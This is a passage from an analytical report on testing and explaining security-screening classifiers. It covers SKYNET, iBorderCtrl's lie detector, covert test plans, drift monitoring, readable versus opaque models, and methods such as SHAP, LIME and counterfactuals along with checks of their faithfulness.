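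Critics disagreed about how much to conclude. Ball called the NSA's use of the algorithm "ridiculously optimistic" on the technology site Ars Technica, but told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* discusses both Ball's criticism and that of Martin Robbins, a Guardian writer who disputed the press accounts of the programme. The slides don't support the suggestion in some of those accounts that the classifier might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. They present the findings as preliminary and don't mention drone strikes, the threshold the NSA used in practice or what analysts did about a high score. They are good evidence that the test was weak, but they provide very little information about operations, especially after 2012.

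Labels remained a problem after SKYNET. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, told a UN human-rights expert that Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza, had at one stage flagged up to 37,000 people for perceived links with Hamas. How broadly a link was defined depended on how the system had been trained. A tester can reduce the problem by recording who established each label, on what evidence, and whether any of the classifier's own inputs played a part. Results for convictions and seized forgeries should be separate from results for mere suspicion. Where no firm outcomes exist, analysts who can't see the scores can judge a mixed sample of high- and low-scoring cases. They will still make mistakes, but the scores won't influence their judgments.

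### Changing populations and adapting adversaries

A test result describes the people and period its data came from. The NSA team saw this when it tried a simpler detector, which compared each phone with the average courier. In early experiments, the detector's false positive and miss rates were both 10–20% at the threshold that made them equal. That test was too easy, and the detector did much worse once the team compared couriers only with phones that had been in Pakistan and had never left the region.

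The population being screened also changes after the test, as airlines open routes and countries issue new passports. Adversaries deliberately change their behavior too. A smuggling ring that sends ten people through an airport learns something from which of them officers stop, even if it knows nothing about the model. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) cites a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, which warned that people can beat lie detectors with mental or physical tricks.

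Testing a classifier on data from after its training period gives some idea of how fast its performance declines. If it detects 80% of forged passports from its training year but 65% from the year after, annual retraining is probably too slow. This test covers only changes that have already happened, so the agency also needs people to try to get past the system, and it has to repeat these attempts after they succeed.

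### iBorderCtrl and secret test results

Secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating a test and often from learning whether one took place. For example, iBorderCtrl was an EU research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with a €4.5 million grant. Outsiders could see one laboratory trial in detail but almost nothing of what followed. One component was meant to detect lies. Travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions by webcam at home, software would score their faces for deception, and a human guard would see the result at the border.

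*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of the detector on 32 volunteers. Fifteen packed a suitcase with harmless items and answered truthfully. The other 17 received false identities, and an assistant slipped a prohibited item into their luggage, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. An on-screen guard then asked everyone the same 13 questions. The software cut the videos into one-second slices and recorded 38 measurements for each, mostly of the eyes, face and angle of the head. This produced 86,586 slices from only 32 people.

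When the researchers divided the slices at random into training and test data, their neural network classified about 97% correctly. When they tested it on people left out of the training data, one truthful and one deceptive at a time, its accuracy averaged 76% for truthful people and 74% for deceptive ones. The random split put slices of the same interview in both sets, so the network could score well by recognising people it had been trained on. A border system screens people who were not in its training data, so only the lower figures are relevant.

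Even those are uncertain. The researchers tested nine pairs, and accuracy for individual people ranged from 10% to 100%. If we count a person as correctly judged when accuracy was above 50%, the network got 13 of 18 right. Assuming these were 18 different people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47%, slightly worse than tossing a coin, to 90%. The researchers also set the score thresholds by hand using data from the same experiment, which tends to overstate accuracy.

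The mix of volunteers was another weakness, as O’Shea and colleagues acknowledged. Seven of the ten women played liars, compared with ten of the 22 men. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that gender was one of the 38 inputs, so the network could gain accuracy by treating women as more suspicious. The test pairs included one truthful woman, and the network's accuracy for her was 38%, the lowest for any of the nine truthful participants. Testing one truthful woman is not enough to show bias against women or rule it out.

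The volunteers also lied because they were told to, and they had little to lose. Even if the figures did carry over to a border, a flag would multiply the odds that a traveller was lying by 0.74 / 0.24, or about 3, compared with 900 in the million-traveller example. If one traveller in 1,000 tells a lie that matters, about 0.3% of flags would be correct. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik reach a similar conclusion from their own Bayesian analysis and consider the detector very unlikely to work in mass screening.

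Accounts of the system's testing at real borders conflict. In The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a reporter tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered honestly, but it marked four of her 16 answers as false. If the laboratory error rate applies to each answer, this is the expected result for an honest traveller. CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the EU's official summary, describes "extensive piloting tests" in three countries and "promising results", but gives no accuracy figure. Yet Johansson (2020), in *Parliamentary question*, replied for the European Commission that the trials had involved only project staff and that the project had not envisaged piloting a working system.

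Patrick Breyer, a civil-liberties activist and later a member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents in November 2018 and sued in March 2019 after the EU's research agency withheld most of them. In December 2021 the EU's General Court gave him access to parts that discussed such technology in general, but let the agency withhold information about iBorderCtrl's own tools to protect the companies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023. According to Karathanasis in *EU iBorderCtrl*, the court held that publishing the project's results would satisfy the public interest in how such systems might work in real conditions.

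That reasoning holds only if the published results include error rates, and the official summary has none. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, his own account of the dispute, the material that is still secret covers how the project dealt with false positives and the risk of stigmatising groups. He also writes that the Commission, answering his parliamentary questions, admitted that the project had never evaluated the detector's error rate or whether it differed between groups. If he is right, full disclosure would have revealed that this testing was never done.

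Techdirt (2023) reported that the project acknowledged the risk of false positives on its website and said there were no plans to introduce the system anywhere in the EU. But research on the idea has continued. *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut* (Bonini, 2026) reports a Dutch MEP's complaint that the research institute TNO and the company VicarVision had used EU money to build a lie detector for border guards. It looks for blinking, hand movements and ways of laughing. Migration commissioner Magnus Brunner replied that the Commission does not fund projects specifically to develop lie detectors for border checks, and that the research had improved understanding of the technology's "limitations and reliability". The next step would be to publish the findings on reliability.

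An agency can allow a credible test without releasing its cases. An independent body with security clearance can hold the test data, run the software on it and publish the number of people tested, the error rates and their confidence intervals. NIST already tests face recognition on images that the vendors never see. Error rates for each type of forgery may have to stay secret, but publishing the number of volunteers in a trial, or the share of honest people the software wrongly flagged as lying, seems unlikely to help a smuggler.

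### A workable test plan

Before testing, the agency should write down the threshold, the error rates it will accept and what it will do if the classifier fails. Otherwise it will be tempted to adjust the standard to fit the result.

The easiest test to run uses held-out data, which are records kept from the developers. All of one person's records should go in either the training set or the test set, preferably with those of known associates, and the test records should come from a later period than the training records. Innocent cases should come from the population that the classifier will screen. This test can rule out a bad classifier within days, but it can't show that a good one will find kinds of offender missing from the files. It also becomes less reliable each time developers see the result and adjust their model.

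Covert tests make up for the shortage of true cases. Testers travel on forged passports or insert invented bookings into the live data without telling the staff on duty. If the classifier flags all 59 forgeries of one type, its miss rate for that type is probably below 5%. This result doesn't cover forgeries the testers didn't think of, so some testers should be told only to get through by any method they can find. Agencies can also plant cases to test reviewers, as a separate exercise. In both kinds of test, someone must keep a confidential list of the planted cases and remove them from the data afterwards, or the next model will be trained on them as if they were real.

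Random inspections should continue for as long as the classifier is in use, even at a low rate. They show how often the classifier misses common offences, and they give developers some outcomes for travellers it did not select. A computer has to pick the travellers, since officers asked to choose at random will choose people who look suspicious to them. The agency must not present a long run of random searches that find no terrorists as proof that the classifier misses none.

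When nearly everyone screened is innocent, an agency can compare false positive rates across nationalities, age groups and sexes without knowing anybody's true status, because the share of each group that the classifier flags is almost the same as that group's false positive rate. With 20,000 travellers from each of two countries, rates of 0.1% and 0.2% would produce about 20 and 40 flags, a gap that chance alone would rarely cause. Differences in detection rates are much harder to measure, because a group may contain only one or two known offenders. Planted cases can help if the testers come from different groups.

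None of this shows whether officers do better with the classifier than without it. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, argue that a system like iBorderCtrl's is justified only if it is more accurate than human experts, and they cite a study in which trained parole officers spotted lies 77% of the time. That condition seems too strict, because a less accurate classifier can still help if it catches cases that officers miss. Even a more accurate classifier can do harm if officers stop thinking for themselves. The parole officers' task also differed from the volunteers' suitcase interview, so the two percentages aren't really comparable.

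A field trial can directly test whether a classifier helps officers. The agency randomly assigns shifts to work with or without it, then compares how many offenders the officers find, how many innocent people they stop and how long their checks take. If real offenders are too rare, the agency can plant the same number of forgeries in both kinds of shift. Suppose officers find 80 of 100 forgeries with the classifier and 65 of 100 without it. The gain is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 27, so the classifier probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The result applies only to those officers, that workload and those forgeries. The gain may also shrink after the trial if enthusiasm for the new tool wears off.

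After deployment, the agency monitors for drift. Each week, for each country and type of document, it compares the number of flags, the spread of scores, the amount of missing data and the share of flags that reviewers confirm with their usual levels. A system that normally produces 1,000 flags a week will vary by about 30 through chance alone, so a week with 1,100 deserves an investigation. But an agency that tracks many series will also get false alarms. Weekly checks on each of CBP's 64 passport models would total 3,328 a year, and about five would be that far from normal by chance. One odd week should therefore lead to an inquiry, not a shutdown. Monitoring also can't reveal a new smuggling method that the classifier always misses, because the flags would look the same as before. The agency has to repeat the covert tests to find such a method.

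A stopping rule sets out in advance when the agency must switch the classifier off. It might apply if false positives for any nationality stay at double their usual rate for two weeks, or if the classifier misses more than three of 20 planted forgeries. These limits are judgements about acceptable harm, and a different agency could reasonably choose others. A manager whose results depend on the classifier should not be the one enforcing them. The rule also has to include a way for officers to choose whom to check while the classifier is off, because a border post with no alternative will keep a failing classifier running.

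## Choosing between a readable model and an explanation of an opaque one

A classifier can pass every test and still give the reviewer no reason for a flag. An agency that wants reasons can either use an interpretable (readable) model or keep an opaque one and add a post-hoc explanation of each output. It should decide before signing a contract, because a vendor can add explanations to a finished product but can't make an opaque model readable. For EU passenger data, the ban on self-learning systems has already narrowed the choice.

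### Rule lists, scorecards and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that an officer reads from the top until one applies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether somebody will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS built the list from Florida data by finding the one with the lowest total of

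(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The developer chooses λ. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

A scorecard awards points for a few facts and adds them up. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within three years of release from five facts, each worth one point or minus one. For example, two or more prior arrests add a point, and being 40 or over takes one away. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, and a total of 3 means 88%. The invented passport model, with its weights of 5 and 2, is already close to a scorecard. Real regressions have weights like 4.73, and rounding them tends to lose accuracy. Newer algorithms therefore search directly for the best whole-number points.

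An additive model uses curves instead of points:

*z* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Staff can plot each curve *f* and check whether it makes sense. For example, the curve for booking time might be high for tickets bought on the day of travel and flat for those bought more than a week ahead. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a common additive model, builds its curves from many small decision trees and can include terms for selected pairs of features.

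Some readable models are much easier to read than others. An officer can apply three rules from memory, but an EBM with 80 curves might take an analyst an afternoon to check. The officer can still see which curves contributed most to a flag, and those contributions are the actual numbers the model added up.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that agencies should use models like these for high-stakes decisions and should not accept an opaque one without a serious attempt to build a readable alternative. Her main objection is that post-hoc explanations can misrepresent the model they are meant to explain. In its usual form, a post-hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first. If the two agreed everywhere, the agency could discard the original and use the imitation. If they agree in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the reviewer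 can't tell which. Even close agreement on outputs doesn't show that the two models rely on the same factors. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record. An imitation that used race could produce much the same predictions, because race is correlated with both, and would wrongly indicate that the original uses race.

A reviewer also needs to combine the score with facts that the model lacks. The score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). A three-rule list needs far fewer entries, and an officer could spot a mistake in one of them.

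Rudin argues that, at least for tables of meaningful features, a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, though many people assume it must be. Her mathematical reason is that many different models fit limited data about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. Her practical reason is that people who can read a model notice errors in its data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, while reading the results and reworking the data brought significant improvements.

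The three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, but experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that a rule list can match the best opaque model. Rudin does cite other studies of reoffending in which readable methods performed about as well as standard machine-learning methods. But reoffending is common and terrorism is very rare, so those results may not apply to counterterrorism.

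Her claim that explanations must be wrong is also too broad. It applies to explanations that imitate a whole model, but a narrower explanation can be exactly true. For example, anyone with access to the model can check the statement "With a card payment, this score would have been 0.2" by changing the payment method and running the model again.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by some 50 researchers (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), proposes another alternative to post-hoc explanation, in which experts verify a system's predictions against real outcomes instead of trying to explain them to users. This is good advice for a baggage scanner, because an officer can open the bag. It is hard to follow in counterterrorism, where an agency seldom learns the true outcome and may have little to judge a prediction by except the reasons given for it.

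### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin's argument is strongest for data in tables, whose columns mean something to a person. A single pixel means nothing, and she accepts that deep neural networks have major advantages in image recognition. Text is similar. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), which deals with software that labels medical records, notes that deep networks often perform better than readable methods but usually need a separate method to explain their predictions.

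Research since 2025 is divided on whether interpretable models perform worse than opaque ones on tabular data. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated modern additive models, and a later review, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), describes the results as strong evidence against the trade-off. The review also tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 classification datasets, the EBM had a slight lead and most of the others had overlapping results. No characteristic of the data reliably predicted which method would perform best, so an agency should try several. The review tested no opaque models, so it can't show what an agency would lose by avoiding them.

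Opaque models have meanwhile improved a great deal. The leading ones are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly synthetic tables. Such a network takes an agency's labelled past cases and a new case, and predicts the new case's label without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that researchers still know very little about how these networks reach their predictions.

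*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) sets up a public leaderboard that compares methods on 51 datasets. It uses the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings for October 2026. The win rates below follow from the Elo formula.

| Method | Elo | How often the leader should beat it | Average shortfall from the best method on each dataset |
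|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model, the leader) | 1,957 | – | 4% |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees, opaque) | 1,410 | 96% | 17% |
| EBM (additive, readable) | 1,254 | 98% | 21% |
| Linear or logistic regression (readable) | 988 | 99.6% | 34% |

Boosted trees were among the strongest competitors to readable models when Rudin wrote, and the EBM is still fairly close to them. The newest foundation models are well ahead of both, so her claim no longer holds up well on this benchmark. But the benchmark splits its data at random, so it doesn't measure how well a model works after travellers or smugglers change their habits. It also leaves out the reworking of features, which Rudin considers the main benefit of a readable model.

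The performance gap between readable and opaque models is very small on some tasks. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine (EBM) scored 0.8430 and the best alternative scored 0.8440, a difference well within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set in advance. The EBM also took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while one foundation model took 19 minutes.

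Loan defaults are a closer parallel to security work because they can be rare. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 classification methods on 14 sets of loan data. The newest foundation models did best on average, with the largest gains where data were scarce or defaults rare. A counterterrorism unit has both problems, so it may lose more accuracy than most by insisting on a readable model. It may also have too few known cases to measure that loss. If one model flags all seven known cases and another flags six, the difference could easily be chance. When a unit can't tell which model is more accurate, the readable one seems the better choice, because staff can examine its rules for mistakes.

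Where an agency can measure the difference in accuracy between a readable model and an opaque one, it should express that difference as a number of flags. Suppose that in the million-traveller example the readable model keeps the 90% detection rate but has a false positive rate of 0.12% instead of 0.1%. It would produce 200 more wrong flags, which would take about 17 hours to check at five minutes each. A manager can then decide whether readable reasons justify the extra checking time.

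Some newer designs are partly readable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that beat other interpretable models on nearly all datasets tested and fell slightly short of boosted trees on three datasets. The model in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) predicts by taking a weighted average of past cases' labels, with weights that users can inspect. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was within 0.2% of that of TabICL, the opaque model it was based on. But TabICL now trails the leading models by about 500 Elo points on classification, and the network that determines which past cases count as similar is still opaque.

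### How the explanation methods work

An agency that keeps an opaque model has to choose among explanation methods. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions users want an explanation to answer, including why, why not, what if and how to. No method answers all of them well.

The example of an invented traveller helps to compare the first three methods. An opaque model gives an ordinary booking a score of 0.1. A one-way ticket alone adds 0.1, cash payment alone adds 0.1, and both together add 0.6. The traveller has both, so the score is 0.7, which is above the threshold of 0.5.

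LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) estimates which features matter to the opaque model in cases like this one. It makes many altered copies of the booking and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily, and reports the linear model's weights as the explanation. The linear model is called a local surrogate because it stands in for the opaque model only for similar cases.

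The result depends on what counts as near. With two features there are only four versions of the booking. If all four have equal weight, the best-fitting line gives the ticket and the cash 0.3 each. If the version that differs in both features has almost no weight, they get nearly 0.5 each, which adds up to more than the 0.6 to be explained. Real bookings have many features, so the software samples copies at random, and two runs can give different answers. Some copies will also be impossible, such as a one-way ticket with a return date.

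SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is for asking how much each feature contributed to the score. It borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *n* is the number of features and the sum covers every group *S* that leaves out feature *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average score when only the features in *S* are known, and |*S*| is the size of the group. The second bracket is therefore what feature *i* adds to that group. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*.

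Two features can come in only two orders, each with a weight of ½. If the ticket comes first, it adds 0.1. If it comes after the cash, it adds 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Its Shapley value is

½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3,

and the cash gets 0.3 by the same calculation. The two values add up to the full 0.6, as Shapley values always do. But a model in which each feature simply added 0.3 by itself would produce an identical explanation, so the reviewer can't see that the combination did most of the work.

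This can mislead an officer. Suppose the traveller shows that he paid cash only because an airline's website rejected his card. Subtracting the 0.3 attributed to cash suggests a score of 0.4, but the model would have given a one-way ticket bought by card only 0.2. Software can avoid the problem by reporting 0.1 for the ticket, 0.1 for the cash and a further 0.4 for the combination. Doing this for every pair of features becomes unmanageable, since a model with 80 features, like SKYNET, has 3,160 pairs. A readable model can be clearer. A rule list needs one line, "if one-way and cash, then flag", and an EBM can include the pair as its own term.

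Calculating exact Shapley values for 20 features means considering more than a million groups of features, so most software estimates the values from a sample. Estimation is getting faster. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a specially built model took 0.06 seconds to produce its explanations, while a standard sampling method took 610 seconds, and the two sets of values agreed closely. Neither method can show whether a flag is correct because, as Baesens and colleagues point out, SHAP divides a prediction among the features whether the prediction is right or wrong.

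A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the output. The software changes one or more features, reruns the model and keeps the nearest version that crosses the threshold. For our traveller, a return ticket alone or a card payment alone would have lowered the score to 0.2. This shows the officer that the flag needed both features, which the Shapley values did not show. Somebody has to define "smallest", though, and there is no natural way to compare changing a ticket with changing a travel date. Rudin adds that the change that matters can differ from person to person. A useful counterfactual also has to be possible, since telling a traveller that he would have passed had he been born in another country gives him nothing to correct.

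Heat maps show which parts of an image raised a classifier's score. Grad-CAM, a common way to make them, starts from grids of numbers inside the network, each showing where in the image some pattern appears. It calculates how much a score, such as the one for "knife", would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly. It then weights the grids by those amounts, adds them together, discards negative values and lays the result over the image as colours.

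A heat map highlights parts of an image without explaining why the network chose a label. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label, so a map that neatly covers the dog is weak evidence that the network recognised a dog. A vendor's demonstration should therefore include maps for wrong labels as well as right ones.

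The simplest way to show a reviewer what a new case resembles is to display the training cases that the network treats as most similar. Prototype networks make the comparison part of the prediction itself. During training, the network learns typical parts of images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. It then compares parts of each new image with these prototypes, multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to reach a label. The reviewer therefore sees the comparisons that produced the label, and Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks. People still can't follow how the network measures similarity. A past case is also useful only if its label is reliable, and a "similar courier" whom officials merely suspected could make a reviewer more confident for no good reason.

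### Four outputs and what a reviewer can use

A traveller's score comes from facts that an officer can name, so a readable model is the natural starting point. If an opaque model proves clearly better, counterfactuals are probably the most useful addition, because officers can connect them with the answers travellers give at the desk. Shapley values are useful as a short list of things to check, provided the display also shows pairs of facts that matter in combination.

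A face-matching network turns each face into a long list of numbers, none of which corresponds to a named feature, and scores how close two lists are. A heat map will probably mark the eyes and nose whether the candidate is the same person, a brother or a stranger. The reviewer needs the two original photographs, the threshold, the size of the gallery and the other high-scoring candidates. A second candidate who scored almost as high as the first is a better warning of a possible false match than a heat map.

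An officer looking at an X-ray image of a suitcase mainly needs to know where the suspicious object is, because the next step is to open the bag and look. A heat map or a box around the object is enough to show this, and similar past scans can help with an unfamiliar shape. Heat maps can also help developers find flaws in a classifier. Rudin describes a medical network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which reflected the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient. A baggage classifier could make the same mistake if most of its weapon images came from one scanner, and a heat map that repeatedly highlighted the margin of the image would reveal it.

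A language model that labels a tip "urgent" can also write a paragraph explaining why. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* warns that a concise summary can be plausible and still have no connection to the calculation behind the label. Requiring the model to quote the passage it relied on is safer, because an analyst can confirm that the quotation exists and judge whether it supports the label. The analyst can also run a counterfactual test by deleting the passage and running the model again. If the label changes, the passage mattered; if not, the model may have used something else, or the document may make the same point elsewhere.

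An agency can also split the task between a language model, which extracts named facts such as a place, a date or a threat against a person, and a short list of rules, which turns those facts into a label. The extraction is still opaque, but the analyst can check each fact against the document. This works better for narrow categories than for broad ones like "relevant to extremism", which nobody can reduce to a few facts.

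### Explanations that could help people evade detection

A smuggler can also use the ticket-and-cash counterfactual to learn what to change. Each explanation reveals a little about the model's decision boundary, and someone who collects enough of them can reconstruct much of it. A readable model is even more exposed, because a single leaked page may contain the whole model.

Rudin doubts that secrecy is generally a good defence. In her view, people can game a system mainly when its designers chose poor measures, and a good measure rewards real improvement. For example, someone who raises a credit score by paying off debts has become a better borrower. This argument fails for most security screening, since a smuggler who learns to look ordinary is still a smuggler. But it does give agencies a reason to prefer features that are hard to fake or closely tied to the offence, because those remain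 somewhat useful after a leak.

A better reply is Cofone and Strandburg's proposal to give different audiences different detail. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes a way to limit what each explanation discloses, for models made of logical rules. Any exact explanation of one flag also discloses how the model treats every other case that fits the same description. The method chooses the completely faithful explanations that disclose as little as possible about the rest of the model.

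In an agency, the reviewer would see the features behind each flag and could change them to see how the result changes. A security-cleared inspector would see the whole model. The traveller would learn which records the agency used and enough about the reason for the flag to correct an error in them, such as a mistaken birth date or another person's conviction. Thousands of officers may use a border system and some will leak what they learn, so the agency should limit and log what-if queries. A traveller who receives only an outline of the reason can't contest an unfair rule, so the inspector would have to do so.

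### Deciding what to buy

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, then trying additive models and more complex ones, and measuring the improvement at each step. Rudin suggests two rules that would make organisations do this. The stricter rule forbids an opaque model wherever a readable one performs equally well. The milder rule only requires anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, and a procurement officer can write it into a tender without waiting for a law. The agency should have its own staff or an independent laboratory build the readable model, because a vendor selling an opaque one has little reason to build a strong competitor.

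| Question before signing | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs facts that an officer can name, such as ticket type or issue date? | Test a rule list, a scorecard and an additive model first | Consider an opaque model, preferably one with built-in prototypes |
| Does the opaque model clearly beat the best readable one on the agency's own recent data? | Convert the gain into wrong flags and missed cases, then decide whether it is worth the lost readability | Buy the readable model |
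| Can the reviewer check a flag against the original photograph, bag or document? | Put the original first on the screen and treat the explanation as an aid | Require reasons specific enough to investigate, and forbid action on the score alone |
| Do combinations of features drive many flags? | Require the display to show important pairs | Accept contributions for single features |
| Will the vendor let the agency rerun the model on altered cases? | Offer counterfactuals and test whether the explanations are faithful | Reject the bid, because nobody could check the explanations |
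| Would a leaked explanation help someone evade the system? | Set a level of detail for each audience and log every query | Give the traveller the same reasons as the reviewer |

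## Checking that an explanation is true and useful

An explanation can misdescribe what the classifier computed, or it can describe the computation correctly and still not help a reviewer notice a wrong flag. For example, if a classifier flags an innocent traveller because he paid cash for a one-way ticket, the explanation "one-way ticket, cash" is faithful to the computation, but an officer who reads it may only become more confident in the mistake. An agency therefore needs to test faithfulness and usefulness separately. Developers can test faithfulness on a computer without knowing which travellers are guilty, which is a real advantage in counterterrorism, but testing usefulness requires observing reviewers as they work.

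### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and reruns the classifier after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, the classifier's score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or ordinary case and adds the features in the same order. The score should then rise quickly if the ranking is faithful.

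The invented model scores an ordinary booking 0.1, a booking with either a one-way ticket or a cash payment 0.2, and a booking with both 0.7. It ignores how late the booking was made. The table compares a good ranking of these three features with a bad one, for a traveller who booked late and paid cash for a one-way ticket.

| Ranking in the explanation | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
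|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, ticket, late booking | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.425 |
| Late booking, ticket, cash | 0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.275 |

Subtracting the deletion average from the insertion average gives 0.15 for the good ranking and −0.15 for the bad one. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores explanations of images in much the same way, using the areas under the insertion and deletion curves.

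A tester can't simply delete a feature, because the classifier needs some value in its place. A card payment is an obvious replacement for cash, but there is no obvious replacement for a traveller's age or a patch of an X-ray image. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs, replacing the deleted pixels with zeros, average values, noise or shuffled patches. The choice of replacement changed which methods ranked best. The paper proves that this happens even for a linear model, where zeros favour one group of methods and random noise favours another. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of the insertion score came from images quite unlike the network's training images. A change in score on such an image may only mean that the network doesn't work reliably on it.

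A vendor could therefore pick the replacement that makes its product look best. The agency should choose the replacement itself, preferably by drawing values from real bookings, and repeat the test with a different replacement. It should also delete features in random order for comparison, since removing almost anything from a case can lower its score.

Some other measures are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks whether the contributions add up to the change in score. Shapley values always pass, even in the example where assigning 0.3 to the ticket and 0.3 to the cash hid the effect of the combination. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight image models and found that one common faithfulness measure barely distinguished between the methods. Rankings from convolutional networks,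 an older design, also did not reliably carry over to transformers, which now dominate computer vision. A vendor's results for an earlier network are therefore weak evidence about its current one.

A version of the replacement problem also arises with text. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), deletion-type tests may unfairly penalise some explanation methods because the tester removes more information when testing one method than another.

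### Repeating the explanation and comparing methods

LIME and most SHAP software rely on random samples, so a tester should first run the explanation several times on the same case. Otherwise the tester cannot tell whether a change in the explanation came from a small change in the input or from a different random sample.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tested how rounding people's ages affected explanations of a model that predicts income from US census data. The study kept the model unchanged, rounded ages into three, five or ten groups, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next. In four of the six rounding schemes, rounding changed LIME's explanations no more than rerunning LIME did, while the changes in SHAP's explanations exceeded its own run-to-run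 variation in all six. Depending on the scheme, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in the contribution of age even though their predicted class stayed the same.

This is less serious than it sounds, because rounding to three groups put the ages given to the model off by 6.4 years on average, so even a faithful explanation might change. The order of the factors hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same for the typical person. A reviewer's screen can reasonably list the main factors in order, but it shouldn't show contributions to two decimal places.

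Stability is also a poor goal by itself, because an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable. Nishankar and colleagues found that attention rollout, a method for transformers, produced consistently stable maps that located the object in the image poorly.

Another check is whether different methods give the same explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen methods disagree. The researchers turned the interviewees' complaints into measures of agreement. Suppose one method lists cash, ticket and late booking as the top three factors, in that order, and another lists ticket, cash and age. The methods share two of three factors, so their agreement is 67%, but neither shared factor has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is zero.

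Agreement between explanation methods varied widely on real data. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 10%. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which regions of a photograph mattered, while two other methods were almost uncorrelated when compared pixel by pixel. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they would choose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the answers were either a personal rule of thumb or an admission that they didn't know.

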